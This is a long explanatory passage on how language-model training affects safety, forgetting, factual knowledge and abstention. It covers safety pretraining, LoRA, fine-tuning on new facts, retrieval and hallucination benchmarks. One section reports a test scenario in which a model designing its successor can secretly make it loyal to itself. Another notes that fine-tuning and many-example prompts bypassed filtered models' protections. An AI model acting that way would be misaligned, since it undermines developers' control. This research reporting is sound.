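Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, changed the pre-training text for models with 1.7 billion weights. They scored web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5. A language model rewrote milder material to explain the harm. For example, a page about postcards of lynchings became a conversation in which a parent tells a child what lynching was. They turned the highest-scoring material into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and explains why, and then turned those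 dialogues into articles about ethics.

They also inserted a warning token at random points in harmful passages, so that the model learned to associate the token with them. When the model generates an answer, software can look one token ahead and drop the continuations most likely to lead to the warning token.

To measure the effect of each change, Maini and colleagues gave all the models the same later safety training and then fine-tuned them on school mathematics, which often weakens refusals. The unsafe-response rates after that were:

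| Pre-training text | Unsafe-response rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a harmfulness score of 0 | 43.8% |
| With milder harmful text rewritten | 33.6% |
| With refusal dialogues added | 25.1% |
| With articles about ethics added | 20.0% |
| With warning tokens as well | about 8% |

Removing all harmful text from the pre-training data made the model less safe than leaving the data unfiltered. Maini and colleagues think that a model that has never seen harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it. Their changes had little effect on scores on standard tests of reasoning and knowledge. They also asked the models 300 harmless questions on controversial subjects and found no increase in refusals, although they mention modest over-refusal elsewhere in the paper.

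O'Brien and colleagues attacked some of these models and found that the filtered versions did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. Prompts that contained a series of examples also bypassed the filtered models' protection.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) studied how a model behaves when it is told that it is an AI system. Web text contains many descriptions of scheming machines, from science fiction to research on AI safety. If a base model continues text in the most likely way, a prompt such as "You are an AI assistant" might lead it to write as one of those machines.

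Tice and colleagues trained four models with 6.9 billion weights and varied only the text about AI in the training data. They tested each model on scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can either follow its developers' specification or secretly make the successor loyal to itself. The unfiltered model chose the bad action 45% of the time. Filtering out most discussion of AI lowered this to 31%. Adding invented documents in which AI systems face such choices and act well, as about 1% of the training tokens, lowered it to 9%. Adding a similar amount about AI systems that act badly raised it to 51%.

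The invented documents described situations like those in the test, so the model might have just learned the answers. Tice and colleagues checked this with 1,503 questions, drawn from textbooks, for which they wrote no documents. The rate on these questions still fell from 40% to 6%, whereas the documents about bad behaviour had no effect. This is good evidence that what the model learned carried over to new scenarios, although the same language model wrote both sets of questions in the same format.

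The benefit also persisted after later training. After identical fine-tuning, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pre-trained with the good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered one. A short round of continued pre-training at the end produced most of the benefit, so a developer could apply the method to an existing base model.

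The average score on seven general tests fell by two to four percentage points. Tice and colleagues call this drop minimal, but the losses were uneven. MMLU accuracy fell from 53% to 47% when they added the documents late, and accuracy on a test of physical common sense fell from 66% to 55% when they added them throughout. They could do only one training run per model, so some of these differences may be chance. The scenarios also test only which option a model picks, and a model that picks well might act differently when it has tools and a long task to complete.

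### The case for keeping some harmful text

In Maini and colleagues' experiment, the model did better when it had seen harmful text in edited form. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) left the harmful text unedited in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained models with about one billion weights on a fixed amount of clean web text, to which they added posts from 4chan, an online forum known for abuse. These posts made up as much as 25% of the total.

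As expected, the base models became more toxic as the share of 4chan text rose, but they also became better at recognising toxicity. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell toxic sentences from harmless ones using the models' internal values. The classifiers were more accurate for the model trained on the most 4chan text. The average gain was only about one percentage point, but more parts of the network tracked toxicity especially well.

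This matters for activation steering, in which a developer finds the direction in a model's internal values that corresponds to toxicity and pushes the values the other way while the model generates text. If a model has seen little toxic text, that direction may overlap with those for unrelated ideas, so a strong push damages other abilities. Steering has fewer side effects when the model represents toxicity more distinctly. With steering, models that had seen some 4chan text produced less toxic output than the model that had seen none, but past a certain amount, more 4chan text made the results worse. Li and colleagues deliberately chose 25% 4chan text as an extreme and advise against using that much in practice.

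The benefit depends on the correction, so anyone who uses the base model directly, or removes the steering from an open-weight copy, gets a more toxic model than if the developer had left out the forum posts. After fine-tuning, Tice and colleagues' model with added stories of bad AI behaviour made bad choices less often than the unfiltered one, which fits Li and colleagues' idea. But the harm persisted through later training in other versions that added the stories at different times, so timing may matter too.

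O'Brien and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile these results with their own. A model can behave badly without any special knowledge, so it may need examples of bad conduct to learn what to avoid. But if a model has not learned precise scientific facts, there is no such knowledge to suppress. On this view, a developer should filter out methods for enhancing a virus but keep some abusive text, preferably with an explanation of what is wrong with it.

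The hypothesis fits most of the evidence, but nobody has tested it in a single experiment. Filtering alone did reduce bad choices in Tice and colleagues' base models, from 45% to 31%, but it made Maini and colleagues' models worse. Tice and colleagues measured what a base model picks when it plays an AI system, whereas Maini and colleagues measured whether a fine-tuned model complies with harmful requests. All the experiments on conduct used models with one to seven billion weights, so they don't show how much bad text a much larger model would need to see, if any.

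## Training a model further on a specialist domain

Because pre-training is so expensive, a hospital that wanted a medical model would normally take an existing model and train it further. This is a fairly cheap way to teach a model the vocabulary and style of language used on a ward, but it is much less reliable for teaching new facts and can damage knowledge the model already had.

### Continued pre-training and supervised fine-tuning

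The hospital could collect treatment guidelines and pharmacology journals and continue pre-training on them, with every token counting toward the loss. Developers usually lower the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, because large steps can overwrite earlier knowledge.

Supervised fine-tuning computes the loss only on the answers, not the questions, and uses much smaller datasets than continued pre-training. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) used up to 20 billion tokens of programming or mathematical text for continued pre-training, but only about 70 to 100 million tokens of questions and answers for fine-tuning.

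A base model trained further on pharmacology still only continues text, so a developer who starts with continued pre-training normally has to fine-tune the model afterwards. Some teams now skip the first step. In *The Aloe Family recipe for open and specialized healthcare LLMs*, Garcia-Gasulla, Bayarri-Planas and colleagues (2026) rejected continued pre-training as ineffective and instead trained their models on medical questions and answers.

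### Low-rank adaptation

Full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, needs a great deal of memory because the training software keeps several extra numbers for each weight it adjusts. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of this cost. It freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds to W:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

The developer chooses the rank, r, and a constant, α, that scales the update. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, B has 4,096 rows and r columns, and A has r rows and 4,096 columns. At rank 16, B and A hold 65,536 numbers each, so LoRA trains 131,072 numbers, or 0.78% of the 16,777,216 in W that full fine-tuning would train. One of the thin matrices starts at zero, so BA is zero and the model behaves exactly as before until training changes it.

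The drawback is that BA can change the matrix's output in only 16 independent directions, compared with all 4,096 for full fine-tuning. A higher rank gives LoRA more freedom but requires training more numbers. At rank 256, it trains 12.5% as many numbers as W holds. Guruprakash and Krithika (2026), in *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals*, report that LoRA loses little quality. They add that QLoRA, a variant that also compresses the frozen weights to four bits each, lets a developer fine-tune a model with 65 billion weights on a single graphics processor.

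Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA fell further behind full training when the model had a lot to learn. They trained Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta with 7 billion weights, on 20 billion tokens of program code. After full training, the model solved 26.3% of a set of programming problems at the first attempt. The best LoRA version, at rank 256, solved 22.4%, a score full training had nearly reached with a fifth of the text. The gap was smaller when they fine-tuned the model on questions and answers about programming. Rank 256 then matched full fine-tuning at about 50%, but rank 16, a more usual choice, reached only 36%. A likely reason for LoRA's lower scores is that full fine-tuning changes the weights in ways that have a rank 10 to 100 times higher than typical LoRA settings allow.

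These results suggest that LoRA would work better for a hospital that wants answers in a house style than for one with a large library of new material for the model to learn.

### What further training makes a model forget

A model uses the same weights for every subject, so an update that improves its predictions about cardiology can also change its answers about pregnancy. If the new training text doesn't mention pregnancy, the training loss doesn't measure whether those answers have become worse. Researchers call a severe decline in earlier abilities catastrophic forgetting.

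Biderman and colleagues measured forgetting with tests of common sense and school science. After the 20 billion tokens of code, the fully trained model averaged 54.5% on these tests and the rank-256 LoRA version 61.7%. After a similar amount of mathematical text, the two scored almost the same. That text is mostly English sentences, so it resembles the pre-training data. On this evidence, a model trained with LoRA forgets less but also learns somewhat less. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that LoRA forgot less even when both methods fitted the new task equally well, but adds that this is not guaranteed.

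Newer experiments suggest that the learning rate matters more than the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning. Biderman and colleagues had trained each method at the learning rate where it learned the new task best. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, compared the methods over a range of learning rates, and LoRA's advantage disappeared. For every LoRA version of a small GPT-2 model, they found a fully fine-tuned version that had learned at least as much and forgotten less. This held when pre-training and fine-tuning used the same optimizer, which is the rule that turns the loss into changes to the weights. Llama-2-7B showed the same pattern, but they trained it only on mathematics questions, where Biderman and colleagues had also found that full fine-tuning gave the better trade-off between learning and forgetting. It is still unknown whether LoRA keeps its advantage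 for code in models of that size.

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight model to use software tools. They compared two runs that differed in learning rate and in batch size, the number of examples used for each update. The run with the lower values scored 1.03 percentage points less on the new task but 9.27 points more on a set of earlier abilities. A developer who tested only the new task would have chosen the other run. In another experiment, they taught a model chemistry and then tool use. Aggressive settings in the second stage produced good tool use but erased much of the chemistry, while gentler settings preserved both.

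A lower learning rate doesn't always help. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a 14-billion-weight base model on reasoning tasks. After one pass through the data, its score for following instructions had fallen from 64% to 54%. With a learning rate one fifth as high, the score fell to 41%. The model trained at the lower rate had also learned less mathematics, so training may have stopped partway through a change in how it answers. But a second pass barely improved its score for following instructions.

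Fine-tuning on a specialist domain need not damage general ability much if the developer measures the damage and chooses the settings accordingly. Joshi and colleagues suggest two rules for choosing between runs. The first is to add the gain on the new task to the change in earlier abilities, which is usually negative, and pick the run with the highest total. The second is to set a maximum acceptable loss and pick the run with the largest gain within that limit. A hospital would probably prefer a fixed limit, but an average over many abilities can hide a serious loss in one of them. For example, *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) describes an 8-billion-weight Llama model that got worse in all 14 fields of a broad academic test after fine-tuning on a narrow set of reasoning problems. Its performance fell by 12% in engineering, 3.7% in law and 1.1% in health.

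Refusals of harmful requests are also among the abilities that domain training can weaken, even when nothing in the training data is harmful.

### Whether fine-tuning adds new facts

Suppose the hospital's pharmacists write question-and-answer pairs about drugs approved last year. The model has never seen these drugs, so each pair trains it to state something it doesn't know. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested how this affects a model's existing knowledge.

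They first had to establish what the model knew. They took simple questions from a public database, such as who founded an organisation or where a place is, and put each one to PaLM 2-S, a Google base model. They asked it ten times, each time with a different set of four worked examples in front. Each time, they recorded the model's most probable answer and also drew 16 answers at random from its probabilities. They sorted the facts as follows:

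| Category | Which answers were correct | Share of facts |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | All ten of the most probable answers | 24% |
| Maybe known | Some of the ten | 23% |
| Weakly known | None of the ten, but at least one random answer | 17% |
| Unknown | None at all | 36% |

"Unknown" therefore means the model failed to produce the answer in 170 attempts. It could still have partly learned the answer, even though these prompts didn't elicit it.

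Gekhman and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown ones much more slowly. Its accuracy on separate test questions peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. As it learned the rest, its accuracy fell. A simple equation described the results well:

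accuracy (%) ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the share of the training set that consists of known facts the model has learned so far, and U is the same share for unknown facts. If half the training set consists of unknown facts, a model that has learned only the known facts should score about 40.6%. Learning the unknown facts too would lower the score to 36.4%.

The damage was greatest when every training example was unknown. Before fine-tuning, the model had answered the highly known test questions correctly with every prompt. It still answered 95.6% of them correctly at the best stopping point, but only 55.8% after 50 passes through the training data. Accuracy also fell on kinds of question absent from the training data.

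Stopping training early avoids most of this, as does removing the unknown examples, which did not reduce accuracy in the experiment. But both methods work by not teaching the model the new facts, so they suit a hospital that wants to change how its model answers but are useless if it wants the model to know about last year's drugs.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the test on newer open models with up to 8 billion weights. They trained each model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts and measured its accuracy on other facts it had known well. The smallest model's accuracy on these other facts peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. When they left out the unknown facts, its accuracy stayed at about 96%.

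The researchers considered three explanations for why fine-tuning on new facts can cause errors. Fine-tuning might teach a general habit of answering without knowledge, new facts might use up limited storage, or new facts might disturb old ones that the network represents in a similar way. To distinguish between these, they trained models on invented facts. When the subjects had plausible names, such as Bergadena, a city they placed in Greece, the model began to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When the subjects had random codes for names, the model forgot almost nothing, even after a million new facts. A general habit or a shortage of storage should have caused errors in both cases, so interference between similar facts is the best explanation of the three.

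If this carries over to medicine, drugs would be a difficult case because pharmacologists deliberately give related drugs similar names. A model that learned the dose of a new antibiotic might become less reliable about older antibiotics in the same family. None of these experiments tested drug names, though.

Kaplan and colleagues also tried two remedies. The first was to train only the attention parts of the network and freeze the rest. The model learned to answer in the right format and kept its old facts, but it learned only 1% of the new ones. This fits the evidence that the feed-forward parts hold facts. The second was self-distillation. They trained the model for one pass on known facts, saved a copy, and then continued training on known and unknown facts together, with a penalty whenever the model's token probabilities moved away from the copy's. The model learned the new facts almost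 as well as with ordinary fine-tuning, and its accuracy on old facts fell by only about 2 points, to 91%. With LoRA, accuracy on old facts was 84% or below.

This suggests that Gekhman and colleagues' result comes from the ordinary method of fine-tuning and may not hold for all fine-tuning. But Kaplan and colleagues measured learning on the same questions they had used for training. Allen-Zhu and Li showed with invented biographies that a model can reproduce a trained text and still fail to use the fact in it. So these results don't show that a model could use a newly learned dose to answer a nurse who worded the question differently.

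### Teaching facts by training or by retrieval

The hospital could instead leave new facts out of the weights and supply them through retrieval. In *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023) compared the two approaches on three open models with 7 billion weights each. They collected Wikipedia articles about events in the United States from August to November 2023, which were too recent for the models to have seen, and had GPT-4 write 910 multiple-choice questions about them. They then supplied the articles in one of three ways: through further training, through further training that also included ten paraphrases of each passage, or through retrieval.

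| Model | Unchanged | Trained on the articles | Trained with paraphrases | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 48.1% | 50.4% | 58.8% | 87.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 35.3% | 21.9% | 39.2% | 58.5% |
| Orca 2 7B | 45.6% | 51.1% | 56.6% | 87.6% |

Retrieval improved accuracy much more than training on the articles did for all three models, and the training made Llama 2 worse than before. Combining the methods didn't help. Mistral scored 83.0% with both paraphrase training and retrieved passages, less than with retrieval alone. On older subjects such as anatomy and astronomy, which pre-training had already covered, retrieval usually beat further training by a smaller margin.

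The test favoured retrieval because GPT-4 wrote each question from a passage in the collection that the software searched. A hospital's nurses would ask some questions that no single passage answers. The models are also three years old. But the paraphrases helped every model, which agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that varied wording makes facts usable. Training might therefore do better with more variation.

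*Synthetic continued pretraining* (2024) takes this much further with a method called EntiGraph. A language model lists the people, places and ideas in a small set of documents, then uses the documents to write new passages about how these relate to one another. For a drug formulary, one passage might compare two antibiotics and another explain how each affects a patient with weak kidneys. The researchers used GPT-4 to turn 1.3 million tokens of real text into 455 million tokens of synthetic text, about 350 times as much, and continued a model's pre-training on the result. When the model answered questions without the documents, its accuracy improved by 80% as much as it would have with access to them. Repeatedly rephrasing the same text helped much less, because new versions soon added little.

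Training can teach a model the contents of a small collection, but it takes a great deal of generated text and still works less well than giving the model the documents. A hospital would also have to trust the model that writes the passages, because a misread dose could end up in hundreds of them. Whenever a dose changed, the hospital would have to generate new text and train again.

Part of the difficulty is that ordinary fine-tuning gives every token in a response equal weight. In *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains*, Heimann and Jacob (2026), of the company Ivo AI, found that for a set of legal questions, citations made up 81% of the weight in the loss and the actual answers only 5%, so most of the training went into reproducing citations. They changed the loss to give answers, citations and ordinary prose the same total weight.

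To test this, they gathered 1,176 facts about housing law in different jurisdictions, for which a model with 9 billion weights gave no confident answer. They scored how well the model separated right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score rose from 0.56 before training to 0.65 with ordinary fine-tuning and 0.76 with the balanced loss. The model still matched 98% of the questions to the right citation. This share fell to 38% when training ignored everything except the answers, though that version scored slightly better on the facts.

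The balanced loss clearly improves on ordinary fine-tuning, but the model still scored only 0.76 on facts it had just studied. In jurisdictions absent from the training data, it scored only 0.60. Housing law in one place is a poor guide to the law elsewhere, so this lower score is what one would expect if the model mostly memorises individual facts.

### Whether specialist models beat general ones

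In 2023, it seemed plausible that each profession would need its own language model. The financial data company Bloomberg pre-trained BloombergGPT from scratch on a mixture of financial and general text. Google made its medical model, Med-PaLM 2, by adapting an existing general model, which cost less than pre-training a new one.

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues now consider pre-training a medical model from scratch too expensive for very limited returns. Their tables also show that general models quickly caught up with Med-PaLM 2. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Med-PaLM 2 scored 79.7% and GPT-4, a general model, scored 81.4%. With elaborate prompting, they reached 86.5% and 90.2%, respectively. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues took these figures from the teams that originally tested the models, without reproducing them.

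A fairer way to test medical training is to compare a medical model with the general model it was built from. Comparing Med-PaLM 2 with GPT-4 can't isolate the effect of the training, because the underlying models differ. Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024) made the fairer comparison in *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, and looked for the best prompt for each model separately, so that neither was tested with instructions written for the other. Nearly all the medical models failed to improve consistently on their general counterparts in answering medical questions. This suggests that some of the earlier gains came from better prompts and unequal comparisons.

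Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues made a similar comparison with newer models. They created the Aloe models by fine-tuning four base models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families on 1.8 billion tokens of public medical data and synthetic examples. They then compared the Aloe models with the general-purpose assistants that Meta and Alibaba had made from the same base models. The table gives average accuracy on several sets of multiple-choice medical questions. In the last column, the medical model also used a retrieval system.

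| Base model | General assistant | Aloe medical model | Aloe with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.2% | 67.9% | 77.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 67.0% | 70.4% | 76.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80.8% | 80.9% | 84.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 80.3% | 82.5% | 85.7% |

Medical fine-tuning raised the Llama models' scores by less than one point and the Qwen models' scores by between two and three and a half points. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues suggest that Meta had already trained its assistant thoroughly, perhaps on medical data too. If so, the value of specialist training depends largely on the gaps left by the general developer, and it should shrink as general training improves. Size mattered far more than specialisation, as the smaller medical models scored about ten points below the larger general ones.

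In every row, the retrieval system added more than the medical training had. The system also gave the model five worked examples and combined 20 answers to each question, so the gain can't be attributed to retrieval alone. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues didn't list scores for the general assistants with the same help, and those assistants might have gained just as much.

Exam scores are also a poor guide to the written answers a nurse would read, because a written answer can contain many false statements, while a multiple-choice answer is a single letter. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues warn that developers have used some of these question sets so often that the models show signs of overfitting to them. The scores measure only accuracy, since the team trained the models for safety in a separate stage.

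In *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models*, Porwal, Sai Prasath and colleagues (2026) used QLoRA to fine-tune the chat version of Llama-2-7B on 1,260 questions and answers about a software library that was probably too new for the model to have seen. They then asked it held-out questions that closely resembled the training ones, and GPT-4 compared its written replies with the expected answers. GPT-4 judged 44% correct, 38% correct but with extra details, and 18% wrong. The replies averaged 86 words, compared with 48 for the expected answers.

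Porwal and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning alone does not reliably prevent hallucination in a specialist field. Their experiment was small and used a model from 2023, so the error rate they found is a poor guide to current systems. The more useful finding is that the model added details that weren't in the expected answers. GPT-4 compared each reply only with the expected answer, so a reply counted as correct could still contain false details. A medical model that did the same might give a nurse the right dose and then add an unchecked claim about using the drug in pregnancy.

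## Training a model to say when it does not know

Ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers teaches a model to answer everything, because every training example contains an answer. Developers can train a model to abstain, but the tests they use to compare models often give them little reason to.

### Why guessing pays

Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model's best guess at the dose of a rare antibiotic has a 10% chance of being right. Guessing earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns none. Guessing would still score higher if the chance were only 1%. Kalai and colleagues (2025) examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for abstaining. The tenth gives partial credit, but may still rate an abstention below a fair answer that contains false details. A developer who chooses training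 methods by these scores will tend to choose ones that encourage guessing.

Telling a model to abstain when it doesn't know the answer isn't enough. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

They propose that each test question should state a confidence threshold, t, and that the penalty for a wrong answer should depend on it. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If an answer has a probability p of being right, then

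expected score = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The average score for answering is above zero only when p, the model's probability of being correct, is greater than the threshold t. For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3.) A model that is 60% sure of a dose would score 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average by answering, so it should abstain. At a threshold of 0.5, the penalty is only 1 point, so the model should answer because it would score 0.2 on average.

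The choice of threshold can change which model ranks higher. Of the two models compared earlier on 100 dose questions, one got 80 right and 20 wrong, while the cautious one got 57 right and 3 wrong. With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, the first model wins by 60 to 54. With a penalty of 3, the cautious model wins by 48 to 20.

Some exams for people, including India's JEE, already deduct points for wrong answers, and so do some hallucination tests. Kalai and colleagues want each question to state how confident a model should be before answering, because otherwise developers have to guess how much caution a test rewards. They also want mainstream benchmarks to adopt this rule, since adding another hallucination test would have little effect while all the other tests reward guessing.

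A model can follow the rule only if its confidence is well calibrated, so that answers it is 60% sure of are right about 60% of the time. Token probabilities are an awkward measure of this confidence because they are split among different wordings of the same answer, such as "40 mg", "40 milligrams" and "forty milligrams a day". Kalai and colleagues therefore suggest testing behavioural calibration by asking questions at several confidence thresholds and comparing the rates of correct and wrong answers. A well-calibrated model should abstain more as the threshold rises. But a calibrated base model still guesses at facts it has never seen, as Kalai and Vempala showed, so later training has to teach it to abstain.

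### Labelling questions by what the model knows

The most direct method is supervised fine-tuning on examples that include abstentions. *R-Tuning* (2023) first checks which training questions the model already answers correctly. In one version, the developer replaces the answers to the questions it gets wrong with a reply such as "I do not know the answer". The main version keeps the correct answer to every question and adds a statement of whether the model is sure of it. This uses all the answers in the data, but it also trains the model to state facts it doesn't know, and Gekhman and colleagues found that such training can damage a model's existing knowledge.

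Models with 3 to 13 billion weights that were trained with explicit abstentions abstained on nearly all questions that have no answer, while models with ordinary fine-tuning seldom did. Larger models were also more accurate on the questions they answered. But unanswerable questions are a fairly easy test, because their wording can reveal that they have no answer. A question about a rare antibiotic that the model has no information about is worded just like one about a common antibiotic.

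Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, tested a similar method on ordinary questions. They had the model answer each training question 256 times and changed the target answer to "I don't know" only if every attempt was wrong. The table gives averages over four sets of general-knowledge questions, which the models answered without retrieved documents.

| Model and training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
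|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no further training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Llama, ordinary fine-tuning | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
| Llama, with "I don't know" labels | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, no further training | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| Qwen, ordinary fine-tuning | 21.3% | 78.7% | 0% |
| Qwen, with "I don't know" labels | 9.8% | 11.3% | 78.9% |

Ordinary fine-tuning eliminated abstention, and the labels restored it. Compared with the original Llama model, the labelled version gave 38% fewer correct answers and 37% fewer wrong ones, so the answers it did give were no more reliable. For Qwen, the share of answers that were correct rose from 27% to 46%, but it answered only about a fifth of the questions.

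The labelling rule may explain some of Llama's errors. The training data taught the model to answer a question even if only one lucky guess in 256 was right, whereas a threshold of 0.5 would have taught it to abstain. The labels also depend on which questions a given model can answer correctly, so developers must relabel the data for each new model. Wei and colleagues argue that this kind of training generalises poorly or makes models too cautious.

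### Preference training on factuality

A single label doesn't suit long answers. If a paragraph about a drug contains eight true statements and two false ones, the model neither knows the subject nor is ignorant of it. Preference training can instead compare two such paragraphs and favour the one with fewer errors. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023) does this with direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which needs no separate reward model. For a prompt with a preferred answer A and a rejected answer B,

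loss = −ln σ(β × [ln(P(A)/P₀(A)) − ln(P(B)/P₀(B))])

P(A) is the probability that the model being trained assigns to the whole of answer A, and P₀(A) is the probability from a frozen copy made before this training began. The first logarithm measures how much more likely training has made A, the preferred answer, and the second does the same for B, the rejected one. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns the difference between them into a number between 0 and 1, and the loss falls as that difference grows.

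At the start, the model and its copy are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of A and halves that of B, the difference between the logarithms is 1.39. With β set to 0.1, the loss is then 0.63. A small β lets the model move further from the copy before the loss levels off. To reduce the loss to 0.105, training has to multiply the ratio of A's probability to B's by nine when β is 1, but by about 3.5 billion when β is 0.1. Even the larger factor can come from small changes to each token's probability, because the probability of a long answer is the product of hundreds of token probabilities. Comparing the model with the copy matters because a model that only maximises a reward can learn to exploit flaws in how the reward is calculated.

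This formula has no term for truth, so the model becomes more accurate only if A is the more accurate answer. The main difficulty is building pairs for which this holds. Software could split each answer into claims and check them against a reference such as Wikipedia, but this rewards agreement with the reference, including its mistakes. It could also ask the model the same question many times and prefer the claims that recur. This needs no reference, but it may favor a popular myth that the model repeats every time.

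Preference training for general helpfulness can make models less accurate. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) found that the usual sequence of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning often led models to state more falsehoods, partly because it trained them on unfamiliar facts. The researchers modified both stages to account for factuality, using DPO in the second, and report more factual responses with no loss in following instructions. Wei and colleagues' comparison supports this finding. After ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, the Llama model answered 20.7% of the questions correctly and 57.8% wrongly, and abstained on 21.5%. It gave fewer correct answers and more wrong ones than the original model, even though it abstained more.

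If a model is scored by counting its false claims, it can improve its score by writing less. If it leaves out the dose for patients with weak kidneys, it avoids an error, but a nurse may not notice the omission. Saying "I don't know the dose for these patients" would be safer, but the model will learn to do this only if the preference pairs or the reward favour it over silence.

### Rewards that separate abstentions from errors

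Reinforcement learning can reward a model's answers based on an answer key. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns −1, "I don't know" is penalized as much as a wrong answer. Wei and colleagues raised the reward for abstaining to 0.

The training algorithm, GRPO, generates several answers to each question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. If the model produces one abstention and one wrong dose, the two-way reward gives both −1, so neither is above average and the model learns nothing from the comparison. With the three-way reward, the average is −0.5, and training makes the abstention more likely. If the second answer had been correct, the average would have been 0.5, and training would have made the abstention less likely.

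In a larger group, an abstention scores above average whenever wrong answers outnumber correct ones. This matches Kalai and colleagues' rule with a threshold of 0.5. The developer doesn't have to label what the model knows. Under the same rule, a hospital that wanted answers only when the model was at least 90% sure would need to deduct 9 points for each error.

The results below are averages over the same four sets of questions, again without retrieved documents.

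| Model and reward | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, two-way reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Llama, three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, two-way reward | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| Qwen, three-way reward | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

The two-way reward made both models more accurate but almost stopped them abstaining. Compared with the original model, Llama's rate of correct answers rose by 4.6 percentage points and its rate of wrong answers by 10.2. The training also removed a useful sign of uncertainty. When Wei and colleagues sampled several answers from the original Llama model and chose the most common one, sampling more answers reduced errors and increased abstentions. After ordinary fine-tuning or training with the two-way reward, the model hardly ever abstained, however many answers they sampled.

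With the three-way reward, Llama kept almost all of the original model's correct answers and gave less than half as many wrong ones. About 60% of the answers it gave were right, compared with 38% before. Qwen lost more of its correct answers, nearly a fifth.

The loss of correct answers looks larger when the models are compared with the same models trained only for accuracy, which a developer might otherwise have used. With training to abstain, Llama's share of correct answers was 5.7 percentage points lower and Qwen's was 10 points lower, while their shares of wrong answers fell by about 43 and 58 points. Most hospitals would accept that exchange, since a nurse who gets no answer can ask a pharmacist. It would be less attractive for a tool that suggests possible diagnoses for a doctor to check, where one correct suggestion may be worth several wrong ones.

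The method reduced errors on all four question sets, and also when the models had retrieved documents. It worked less well on MuSiQue, whose questions require a model to combine several facts. Llama answered 8.2% of these questions correctly and 16.0% wrongly, so about two thirds of its answers were still false. None of the four sets tests specialist medicine, so these results are weak evidence that a model would withhold a drug dose when it should. Both models are also far smaller than the leading ones.

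### How current models score

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tested whether leading models abstain when they should. It comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The original test had 6,000 difficult questions in six fields, including health and law. The models had no search tools and were told to answer only if confident, because an abstention was better than an error. The main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which again implies a confidence threshold of 0.5.

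When the test launched in November 2025, only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a program that always abstained would have ranked fourth. By November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54 points, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The following results are approximate and inferred from the published scores. The last column also includes partly correct answers, and the April figures come from an earlier Artificial Analysis leaderboard.

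| Model | Date of results | Correct | Wrong | Abstained or partly correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | November 2025 | 39% | 49% | 12% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | November 2025 | 36% | 31% | 33% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 57% | 37% | 6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | November 2026 | 68% | 22% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November 2026 | 59% | 5% | 37% |

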